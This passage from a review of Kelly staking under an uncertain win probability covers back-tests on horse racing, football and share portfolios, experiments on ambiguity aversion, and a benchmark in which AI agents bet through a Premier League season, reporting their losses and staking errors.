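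Half Kelly ended with 743, and its log growth was 54% of full Kelly's, whereas theory predicts 75% when the probabilities are right. The results were therefore better than the model predicted, through luck or because the model underestimated its edges. In such a sample, halving every stake reduces growth by more than usual, so the test is a poor guide to how much a bettor should shrink her stakes.

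Metel's robust method did best. It looks for bets whose expected growth is likely to stay above some level despite uncertainty in the coefficients. He tried required probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, which gave final wealth of 1,087, 1,115 and 1,244. The most cautious version, which made the most money, bet on 250 races per set instead of 493 but staked more on each. The gain may come from avoiding races where the model was least reliable, which would be a real advantage of taking the spread into account, or from a few winners at long odds. Metel gives no standard errors that would help to tell which.

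In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, the size of price moves is uncertain, while p is fixed at one half. A share price is multiplied or divided by u in each period, and bonds pay 5%. If u is 1.5, the investor should put 20% of her wealth in the share. If she mistakenly thinks u is 3, she puts in 46%, and her growth rate falls slightly below that of the bonds.

The paper's remedy uses put options, which pay out when the price falls below an agreed level. The investor splits her starting wealth between two portfolios. One tends to buy puts and does better than the ordinary Kelly portfolio if price moves turn out larger than she thought. The other sells puts and does better than the Kelly portfolio if the moves are smaller. In the long run, the better of the two makes up most of her wealth, so her growth rate approaches that portfolio's rate. The money in Thomas Cover's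 universal portfolio ends up mostly with the best strategy for the same reason.

An investor who splits her money equally between the two portfolios always ends with at least half the wealth that the better one alone would have produced. Her growth rate can therefore be lower by up to 0.14 per period over 5 periods, but only by up to 0.002 over 300. This is consistent with the paper's 500 simulated histories, in which the split is reliably the best choice after 300 periods but not after 5.

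The investor can't count on this gain, because it depends on the people on the other side of the trade making the same mistake about u as she does. In the model, the options are priced with her mistaken value of u, so they are too cheap when the real moves are larger than she assumed and too expensive when they are smaller. If the other side knew the true u, the options would be fairly priced and this profit would disappear.

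## Back-tests on betting odds and market returns

A back-test applies a staking rule to past odds or prices and calculates how much money the rule would have made. The even-money bettor could run one on her own 20 trial bets. With 12 wins and 8 losses, a 20% stake would have turned a dollar into $1.50, and a 10% stake would have turned it into $1.35. The 20% plug-in stake was bound to do better, because the best fixed stake on any record is the Kelly stake for that record's own win rate, so she can't use the result to judge whether 0.60 is too high. A more useful back-test sets the rule on one stretch of data and measures the result on another, which is called out-of-sample testing.

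### Staking rules on three sports

In *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) tested staking rules on 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 NBA basketball games and 32,000 football matches, using a model for each sport that forecast events it had not seen. They tuned each rule on a training set, for example by choosing the fraction of the Kelly stake to bet, and then applied the chosen setting to a separate test set. They ran each test 1,000 times, shuffling the games and leaving out a random tenth of them each time. The table shows the median final wealth per dollar and the lowest wealth reached at any point in any run.

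| Rule | Horses: median | Horses: lowest | Basketball: median | Basketball: lowest | Football: median | Football: lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Kelly | 4.11 | 0.00007 | 0.000009 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 | 0.003 | 2.40 | 0.11 | 10.05 | 0.03 |
| Drawdown-limited Kelly | 3.30 | 0.009 | 2.21 | 0.14 | 10.25 | 0.09 |
| Worst-case Kelly | 2.97 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 0.23 | 6.2 | 0.28 |

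Uhrín and colleagues count a run as ruined if wealth ever falls below 0.01% of the starting amount. Full Kelly was ruined in every basketball and football run, and the three cautious versions never were. This definition is lenient enough that fractional Kelly's worst football run did not count as ruined, although it lost 97% of the starting money at some point. Informal rules did badly even where the model had an advantage. Staking the difference between the model's probability and the bookmaker's led to ruin in 85% of the horse-racing runs.

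The basketball and football models forecast less accurately than the bookmaker, yet the cautious rules made money with them. An example from the review helps explain why. A coin has a 40% chance of landing tails. The bookmaker thinks the chance is 35% and, after taking a 5% margin, pays a profit of 1.71 per unit staked. The bettor thinks it is 45%, so her forecast is no better than the bookmaker's. She is right that tails is a good bet, but she believes her expected profit per unit staked is 0.22 when it is 0.084, so her Kelly stake is 12.8% of her bankroll instead of 4.9%. At the full 12.8%, her growth rate is −0.0030 per bet, so she loses money over time. At half that stake it is +0.0019, close to the maximum of 0.0020.

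The review concludes that fractional Kelly is the most suitable rule for most bettors, provided they tune the fraction properly. The basketball and football results support this well, but they are less informative about the drawdown limit, which did about as well as the simple fraction. Worst-case Kelly was the safest rule in every test but gave up a good deal of growth. On the horse races, where the model was more accurate than the public, full Kelly had the highest median.

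I put less weight on the horse-racing figures because luck could easily account for the whole profit. When a bettor stakes a share of her current wealth on one race at a time, the order of the races doesn't affect her final wealth. The 1,000 runs therefore end differently only because each leaves out a different tenth of the races, and the standard deviation of their log wealth is about three tenths of what it would be over 1,000 fresh sets of races. Even this reduced standard deviation was about 1.6 for full Kelly, judging by its mean and median, compared with a median log wealth of 1.4.

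None of the ten rules in the review averages over a distribution for p, so the review doesn't directly compare the two approaches to an uncertain probability. Tuning the fraction has a similar effect to using a prior, though, because it uses the training data to set how far to trust the model.

### Benter's horse-racing system

In the mid-1980s, Bill Benter began using a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong. He and his partner, Alan Woods, lost $120,000 in their first season. Bloomberg's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* puts his eventual winnings at close to a billion dollars.

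Benter's system estimates each horse's chance of winning in two stages. A first model uses facts about the horse and the race, such as past speed and rest since the last race. A second model combines that estimate, f, with the probability π that the public's odds imply. The blended probability is proportional to

f^α × π^β

and the system rescales the results so that the probabilities in each race add up to 1. It chooses the weights α and β to fit the results of past races.

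For the even-money bettor, π is 0.50, so the formula multiplies the log-odds of her own estimate by α. If α is one half, her 0.60 becomes 0.55 and her stake falls from 20% to 10%, the same as with her Beta(10, 10) prior. She had to choose that prior by judgement, whereas Benter could estimate from thousands of races how much his model added to what the public already knew.

The blend should remove most of the overconfidence that comes from betting only where the model disagrees with the market. Benter still staked a fraction of Kelly, because full Kelly causes large swings in the bankroll and an edge estimated from past races may shrink in future ones. Another reason for caution, specific to racetracks, is that winning bettors share the pool left after the track's cut, so a large bet lowers its own odds.

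Suppose a pool holds $1 million, of which $100,000 is on one horse, and the track keeps 17.5%. Each dollar on the horse returns $8.25 if it wins. If its chance of winning is 14%, the edge is 0.155 and the Kelly stake is 2.1% of wealth. A bettor with $1 million who treated the odds as fixed would stake $21,400. But any bet above about $17,500 pushes the odds down so far that it loses money on average. A bet of $8,400 has the highest expected profit, about $625, regardless of the bettor's wealth.

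Back-tests usually ignore limits on how much can be bet. Noon (2014), in *Extending Kelly Staking Strategies to Peer-to-Peer Betting Exchanges*, limited each bet to the money on offer at Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against one another. Over 330 Premier League matches, starting from £500, market size began to hold back growth at about £2,000 of wealth for bets on the number of goals, £10,000 for match results and £50,000 for exact scores. Noon fitted the probabilities to the whole season, including the matches he bet on, so his growth rates benefit from hindsight, but the limits on bet size don't depend on it. These limits also matter for prediction markets, where customers trade with one another too and a back-test can easily assume unlimited bets at the last quoted price.

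Benter's record is strong evidence that a blended probability and a reduced stake can work, because he bet real money in actual betting pools. It is weaker evidence about which fraction of the Kelly stake is best, since we don't know how he would have done with a different one. His record is also subject to selection bias, because people tell his story because he won.

*The Capital Growth Theory of Investment* compares full and half Kelly in a test at the Churchill Downs racetrack, using true chances estimated from the horses' win odds. Full Kelly turned $2,500 into $16,861 and half Kelly turned it into $6,945 with smaller swings, while betting on the favourite left $480. Half Kelly earned 54% of full Kelly's log growth, the same share as in Metel's Tokyo races. In both tests, the stake that would have maximised growth in hindsight was well above full Kelly, but a bettor who used it at the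 next meeting would be overbetting.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

*An Investigation of Sports Betting Selection and Sizing* (Beggy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) back-tested Kelly stakes with a starting bankroll of $10,000 on football matches in the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The strategy was to use the average odds across bookmakers as a guide to the true probability, and to bet whenever one bookmaker's odds exceeded the average by a set margin.

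| Margin required | Bets | $50 on each bet | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 79,860 | Ruin | Ruin | Ruin | Ruin |
| 5% | 10,275 | +$10,000 | Ruin | Ruin | +$40,374 |
| 10% | 369 | +$2,934 | −$1,549 | +$115,097 | +$62,425 |

In one run, full Kelly staked 90% of the bankroll on a single match and lost. A Kelly stake is always below the estimated chance of winning, so the average odds must have implied a chance above 90% for that team, while one bookmaker offered odds far too high for that chance. Such a gap may come from a data error or from a bookmaker that had not yet updated its odds after news. Searching for the largest gaps is therefore prone to the optimizer's curse. Capping each stake at 20% didn't save the bankroll.

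Beggy and colleagues recommend half Kelly with a 10% margin. The three Kelly results in that row fit a growth curve that peaks at about half Kelly, as expected if the real edges were about half the estimated ones. But they chose this rule as the best of twelve combinations and tested it on the same matches. They had also excluded odds above 4.0 after finding that such bets led to ruin sooner. With 369 bets, the 16% return on the flat $50 stakes has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the real edge could be a third of that return or nearly twice it.

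Two of their summary statements don't match their figures. They write that full Kelly led to bankruptcy in every scenario, but it lost only $1,549 with the 10% margin. They also report an annual return of about 80% over 11 years, but growth from $10,000 to $125,097 in that time is about 26% a year. They don't report the largest fall in wealth during that period.

A bettor might not have been able to place these bets, either. Uhrín and colleagues note that bookmakers often limit each customer's stakes, and bookmakers have the most reason to withdraw odds that are clearly out of line.

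### The same error in share portfolios

An investor who puts average past returns into a portfolio formula makes the same mistake as a bettor who uses the observed win rate. The usual formula, from the economist Harry Markowitz, maximises the average return minus a penalty proportional to the variance. When the penalty is half the variance, this difference approximates the growth rate for small stakes, so the portfolio is close to the Kelly portfolio.

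The error can be much larger with several shares than with one bet. Suppose two shares both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first share's return at 9%, the formula tells her to put 635% of her money into it and to short the other (sell borrowed shares) for 535% of her money. Because the two prices nearly always move together, a one-point difference in return looks like a nearly riskless profit.

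DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 such portfolio models on seven sets of monthly returns. Their benchmark puts an equal share of the money into each asset. At each date they estimated the inputs from a recent window of data, usually the last 120 months, and recorded the next month's return. The table gives three of the results from their 2006 draft, *1/N*. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation.

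| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised out of sample | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| American shares by size and value, with four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

In each row, the optimised portfolio is at least one and a half times as good as equal weights with hindsight, but worse out of sample. In the international data, the weight on the world index ranged from about −80,000% to +256,000%. Part of that range comes from rescaling the weights to add up to 100%, which can mean dividing by a number close to zero.

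None of the 14 models, including those that allowed for uncertainty, was consistently better than equal weights. One Bayesian model moves each estimated return only 31% to 66% of the way towards a common value, and it did little better than the raw estimates. The best results came from models that ignored average returns, used only the variances and correlations, and banned short sales. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with 25 shares, the plain optimised portfolio would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights.

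Several models had somewhat higher Sharpe ratios than equal weights in some of the data, so the result does not show that equal weights are the best portfolio, though the differences were rarely large enough to rule out chance. A Sharpe ratio stays the same when an investor doubles everything she holds, so this comparison tests how she divides her money among shares more than how much she invests.

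### How much the estimation error costs

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, measure the size of the investment as well. They calculate the average return minus the variance penalty, which is the certain monthly return, above the interest rate, that the investor would value equally. If she knows the variances and correlations but estimates the returns of N shares from T months of data, her expected loss compared with knowing the true returns is

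N / (2γT)

where γ is her risk aversion. With one share and a risk aversion of 1, this is 1/(2T), the same as the loss of about 1/(2n) per bet for a bettor who relies on n trial bets. Each extra share adds another unknown return and another loss of the same size.

When she also has to estimate the variances and correlations, her positions are too large on average, by a factor of T/(T − N − 2), and the errors in the two sets of estimates magnify each other. Kan and Zhou find the best multiple of the plug-in portfolio to hold. It is the product of two factors, and the one that corrects for errors in the returns is

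θ² / (θ² + N/T)

where θ is the highest Sharpe ratio available if everything were known. For one share, it is Baker and McHale's shrinkage factor again.

One of Kan and Zhou's examples has ten shares, a risk aversion of 3 and a θ of 0.2. The table applies their formulas to it with 120 months of data.

| Rule | Share of the plug-in portfolio held | Expected result per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in estimates | 100% | −1.32% |
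| Bayesian with a flat prior | 89% | −0.91% |
| Best multiple that doesn't use θ | 82% | −0.65% |
| Best multiple if θ is known | 26% | +0.20% |
| True returns and variances known | not applicable | +0.67% |

The investor should hold about a quarter of the plug-in portfolio. With less than 296 months of data, holding the full amount leaves her worse off than keeping all her money earning interest.

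The second row bears on the choice between a point estimate and an average over a distribution. A Bayesian with a flat prior averages over everything she doesn't know, and Kan and Zhou prove that she always does better than the plug-in investor. But averaging cuts her holdings by only 11%, when she should cut them by 74%. As with the bettor who used a flat prior on bets with small edges, averaging helps much only when the prior contains real information.

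θ is also unknown, and Kan and Zhou propose ways to estimate it. They also show that adding a third holding, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, raises the expected result further, because its errors partly offset those of the first. These calculations assume normally distributed returns, but extreme returns are more common in share markets than a normal distribution implies. Kan and Lassance's *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty* shows that estimated portfolios then do worse, and that the investor should keep still more money in the riskless asset.

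Later tests have mostly confirmed that equal weights are hard to beat. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 comparison with newer data and found that this was still true. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* examined 13 rules whose inventors had reported that they beat equal weights. All 13 did so on one standard dataset of 25 American share portfolios, but the result reversed when Li repeated the comparison on a large number of datasets. Like Beggy, researchers who develop rules on the same few datasets choose among many candidates by their results on data that everyone has already seen.

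### A better probability or a better stake?

At even odds, half Kelly with a win probability of 0.60 and full Kelly with 0.55 both stake 10% of wealth. So when a cautious rule wins a back-test, the wealth record alone isn't enough to determine whether the rule or a lower probability estimate was responsible.

The same equivalence holds at other odds. So when Uhrín and colleagues tuned the fraction on past matches, they were in effect estimating how much weight to give the model relative to the bookmaker's odds, as Benter did with α and β. Fractional Kelly did so well in their test largely because it corrected the model's probabilities.

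When half Kelly beats full Kelly in a back-test, a bettor can look for the reason by checking how often her bets won as well as her wealth. If the bets she rated at 60% won 55% of the time, her probabilities were too high, and she should correct them. If they won 60% of the time, the likely reason is an unlucky run or having several bets open at once. She needs about 400 bets to tell a 55% win rate from a 60% one. She should count only the bets she would have placed, because her forecasts may be accurate for other matches but inaccurate where they disagree with the market.

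Milas (2022), in *A simulation study of the Kelly betting criterion*, separates them by simulating the forecaster instead. He took the results and average bookmaker odds of 55,659 men's tennis matches from 2001 to 2021. The simulated bettor's probability for each match is the bookmaker's, moved slightly towards the actual winner, plus random error. The bettor therefore has a real edge of a known size, and only the staking rule varies. The table shows the natural logarithm of the final bankroll, averaged over 500 simulations, with the largest of the three error levels he tried.

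| Shift towards the actual winner | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly | One-tenth Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −402 | −79 | −12 | 1.6 |
| 2% | −25 | 106 | 81 | 40 |
| 3% | 354 | 292 | 174 | 77 |

With the same matches and the same random error, the best of these four stakes ranges from a tenth of Kelly to full Kelly, depending on how good the forecasts are. A fraction's success in a back-test with one model is therefore weak evidence that it suits a bettor with a different model. When Milas reduced the random error, full Kelly made money even at a 1% shift.

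The winnings are unrealistically large. A log bankroll of 77 is a sum with more than 30 digits, which no bookmaker could pay. The odds also mattered as much as the stake. With a 1% shift and one-tenth Kelly, taking the best available odds instead of the average raised the log bankroll from 1.6 to 21, which makes the bankroll several hundred million times larger. A real bettor would get only a small part of that gain, since she would need accounts and money with many bookmakers, all willing to keep taking her bets.

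## Experiments with people and AI agents

Unlike a back-test, which applies its staking rule to every bet, people and AI agents have to think of a sensible rule and then keep to it. Many do neither, even when they know the odds exactly.

### Betting on a coin with known odds

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment that gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails at even money, and they took home their final balance, up to $250. They learned of the cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

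The players bet at even money on a coin known to land heads with probability 0.60, so the Kelly stake was 20% of their bankroll. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, always staking 10%, 15% or 20% on heads gave a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the players reached it, 28% went broke, and a third ended with less than the $25 they started with.

The 95% figure assumes 300 flips, or one every six seconds. The players averaged 119, partly because some went broke or reached the cap early. Over 119 flips, a constant 20% stake reaches $250 only about two thirds of the time, and a 10% stake about 40% of the time. Slow play explains some of the shortfall, but not the bankruptcies. Haghani and Dewey counted players as broke if they finished with less than $2. By the drawdown bound for a known p, a player who always stakes 20% has at most an 8% chance of ever falling below $2, and one who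 always stakes 10% has less than a 0.1% chance.

The average stake was 15%, which is reasonable for a game with a cap, but stakes varied too much. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Others raised their bets after losses to win the money back. Since the growth lost to volatility depends on the squared stake, a strategy with a reasonable average stake can still have a negative growth rate. For example, a player who stakes 5% on seven flips out of nine and 50% on the other two also averages 15%, but her growth rate is slightly below zero, compared with 0.0188 at a steady 15%.

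Two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, and nearly half did so more than five times. Some may have doubted the stated odds, since a quarter of those who were asked about the odds afterwards and answered didn't say they believed them. But the 13 who bet on tails most often tended to do it right after a run of heads. Someone who doubted the 60% and was learning from the results would have done the opposite, because each head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

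A player who thought the coin equally likely to be fair or 60% heads would have put the mean probability of heads at 0.55 and staked 10% of their bankroll on each flip. Over 300 flips, that stake reaches the cap as often as the full 20%, so allowing for doubt about the coin would have lost the player little. In this game, staking the same fraction every time mattered much more than whether that fraction was 10% or 20%.

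Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion. One of them barely doubled her money, and another had only broken even after about 100 flips.

### Urns with unknown contents

Haghani and Dewey's players were given a probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed a way to test how people treat a probability they don't know. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) describes and extends his method.

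One urn holds five red balls and five black ones. A second urn also holds ten balls, but you don't know how many are red. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $20 if the colour matches. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour it is.

No single probability fits these choices. Let r be the probability a person gives to drawing red from the second urn. If she prefers to bet on red from the first urn, where the chance is 0.5, r must be below 0.5. If she also prefers to bet on black from the first urn, 1 − r must be below 0.5, so r must be above 0.5. She treats each colour in the second urn as worse than an even chance, although one of them must come up. She could get exactly an even chance from that urn, whatever it contains, by tossing a fair coin to pick her colour.

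This ambiguity aversion conflicts with the rule that only the mean of p matters for a single bet. But people have no distribution to average for the second urn, so they might accept the rule and still distrust that urn. Halevy tested this by adding two urns whose uncertain contents came from a known process. For the third urn, a randomly drawn ticket numbered from 0 to 10 set the number of red balls. For the fourth, the ticket was either 0 or 10, so the balls were all red or all black.

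The chance of winning is one half with either of the new urns, the same as with the first. The third urn resembles the bettor's situation with a flat prior, since p can be anything from 0 to 1 and averages 0.50. Someone who works out that average treats all three urns alike. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery.

Halevy asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia to choose a colour for each urn and state the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer then made a random offer. If the offer was above the student's price, she sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise she played it. Students did best by stating their true value, because a higher price could make them miss an offer they would have liked and a lower one could make them sell for too little. The table gives the average prices in Canadian dollars.

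| Urn | Contents | $2 prize (104 people) | $20 prize (38 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 red, 5 black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 3 | 0 to 10 red, all equally likely | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely | 0.95 | 7.74 |

On average, people disliked an uncertain p even when they knew its distribution. In the $20 round, they priced the third urn 13% below the first. Only 23 of the 142 gave the same price to all three urns with a known process, and 22 of those 23 also gave that price to the unknown urn. The other 119 didn't reduce the compound lotteries to their overall odds, and only six of them were indifferent to ambiguity.

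Seventeen of the 22 priced every urn at exactly half the prize. Halevy notes that they may have calculated the expected value or just picked a convenient number, but the link remains statistically clear when they are excluded. The test is also strict, because one careless price can put someone in the group who don't reduce.

Most of the other students followed one of two about equally common patterns. About a third of all the students fitted neither exactly, so Halevy assigned them to the closer one. In one group, prices moved steadily in one direction, usually down, as the spread of p widened from the first urn to the third and then the fourth. These people disliked the spread itself, as in the smooth ambiguity model. The other group valued the first and fourth urns about equally and usually priced only the third lower. The fourth urn has the widest possible spread, but the ticket alone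 decides the outcome. These people seem to dislike having to think through two layers of chance, rather than uncertainty about p.

The 13% markdown on the third urn gives a rough idea of how the same attitude would affect the even-money bettor. If prices are proportional to the chance of winning, the markdown amounts to treating an even chance as 43%. The same cut would lower her 0.55 to 0.48, and she wouldn't bet. But the variance of p in the third urn is about 17 times the variance of her posterior. If the markdown shrinks in proportion to the variance, her 0.55 becomes about 0.546 and she stakes 9% instead of 10%. There is no reason to expect it to shrink for people in the second group, who react to the layers.

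Halevy also considers an explanation, developed with Vincent Feltkamp, that makes the aversion look less foolish. Suppose the prize depended on two draws from the same urn, with the first ball replaced before the second draw. The chance of losing both would be 25% with the first urn and 35% with the third, so a risk-averse person would be right to prefer the first. Outside the laboratory, people often face the same unknown probability several times. They may have learned a habit that suits a series of bets and applied it to a single bet, where only the mean probability matters.

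### Later experiments

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, ran a similar test in France with €50 prizes and deliberately included people with strong mathematical training. Of their 115 subjects, 75 were students at an elite engineering school and 40 came from other fields.

| Group | People | Reduced compound lotteries | Indifferent to ambiguity | Both |
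| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halevy's students | 142 | 23 | 28 | 22 |
| French engineers | 75 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Other French students | 40 | 6 | 15 | 6 |

About 15% of people in each group reduced the compound lotteries, so this finding seems solid. The link with ambiguity was weaker in France. More than half of the people who were indifferent to ambiguity didn't reduce, and four of the 11 engineers who did reduce were still averse to ambiguity. These four suggest that ambiguity aversion doesn't come only from failing to multiply probabilities, a mistake that teaching could correct. Four people are not many, though, and the engineers were no more likely than the others to reduce.

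A separate study with 94 other subjects measured how much less people valued two-stage bets than simple bets with the same average chance of winning. The markdown was about 5% when that chance was one half. In euros, it rose from €0.36 at a one-in-twelve chance to €2.23 at eleven in twelve. Much of it came from the non-engineers, whose markdown at one half averaged €2.36, compared with €0.14 for the engineers. So a group's average valuation can be close to one based on the mean probability even if few of its members use the mean exactly.

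*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports an experiment in which most of the students and policy makers reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were simple enough. The link between attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to compound uncertainty was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when its probabilities were given. The even-money bettor's posterior is partly subjective because she had to choose a prior.

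These experiments measure what people prefer, so they can't show whether a bettor should lower her own p. The proof that only the mean of p matters for one bet holds however few people act on it. In practice, the experiments are useful as a warning about intuition. Someone who stakes less because an estimate feels shaky may be reacting to a complicated calculation, and the size of her reduction may have little to do with how uncertain p is. The subjects also set prices for small prizes and never chose a fraction of their wealth to stake, so the results are weak evidence of how people size bets when p is uncertain.

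### AI agents betting on a football season

An AI agent, here a language model that can write and run code over many steps, doesn't have to rely on intuition. In April 2026 the AI company General Reasoning published *KellyBench*, which tests whether such agents can build a forecasting model and use it to bet sensibly. Each agent goes through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. It has match results going back to 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and it receives new data after each matchday. It can bet on the result of a match or on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. It must bet on every matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny. Its score is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll.

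General Reasoning ran each of five models through the season five times. The table gives the results as of April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores describe only the versions tested.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that went broke | Log loss minus the market's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
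| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six went broke. The last column measures forecasting by log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were worse than the odds.

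At fair odds, a full Kelly bettor's log growth per bet is the market's log loss minus her own, so a log loss 0.016 higher than the market's means losing about 1.6% per bet. Over the 115 bets that GPT-5.4 made in an average run, that would leave about 16% of the bankroll, and the bookmaker's margin of about 5% would reduce this share further. The GPT-5.4 agents kept 92% on average. They mostly staked fixed shares of 4% to 8%, and one run correctly cut its bets to a penny on most matchdays after finding that its forecasts were no better than the closing odds.

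General Reasoning attributes the losses mainly to poor forecasting and says poor staking made them worse. The table supports this, since the models with the worst forecasts lost the most. But some of the staking was bad enough to ruin a good forecaster. In nine runs the agent used no principled rule to size its bets, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never ran it when betting. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct fractional Kelly function, then accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. A Gemini agent staked 38% of its bankroll on 13 bets placed at once on the second matchday.

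The two kinds of error combined in a run by Claude Opus 4.6. For the first match of the season, the agent's model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on those numbers is 32% of the bankroll, and the agent staked about a quarter of that. It also bet on a draw and on few goals, and lost 12.7% of its money when all three bets failed.

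Quarter Kelly cut this stake in the same proportion as every other, though the estimate was far less reliable than most because Burnley had just been promoted and the model had little relevant data on them. If the agent had described its uncertainty with a distribution centred on the market's figure, wide or narrow depending on its evidence for each team, it would have ended up much closer to 12.5% for this match. The agent later rebuilt its model to blend in the bookmaker's odds, much as Benter did. Its bankroll, which had fallen from £220 to £135, recovered to £219.

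In another Opus run, a back-test showed an impossible return of 9,858% because the model had already seen the test matches. The agent bet quarter Kelly with a cap of 8% of the bankroll and made a profit of 21.5%. These limits kept the stakes reasonable, but the profit could easily be luck. When General Reasoning resampled the daily results of the five Opus runs, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit.

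A single season, with the same matches in every run, is also too little data to rank the best two models. One run of GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, so longer tests are expensive. The season had finished before the models' training data ended, and one GPT-5.4 agent recalled the score of the Burnley match. The rules told agents to bet only by a systematic method, and General Reasoning saw no sign that they used such memories. If they did, it should have raised their returns.

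The runs can't show whether a point estimate or an average over a distribution gives better stakes, because each agent chose both its forecasts and its staking rule. A direct comparison would have to apply both methods to the same forecasts, as Milas did with tennis matches and Kelly fractions.

General Reasoning also asked people to try the task. One, who had two years' experience with football models, spent a week on it, tested around 260 inputs, corrected for the number of tests, and kept fewer than ten. The resulting model identified only 39 bets worth making all season and returned 5.1%. Its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on those bets.
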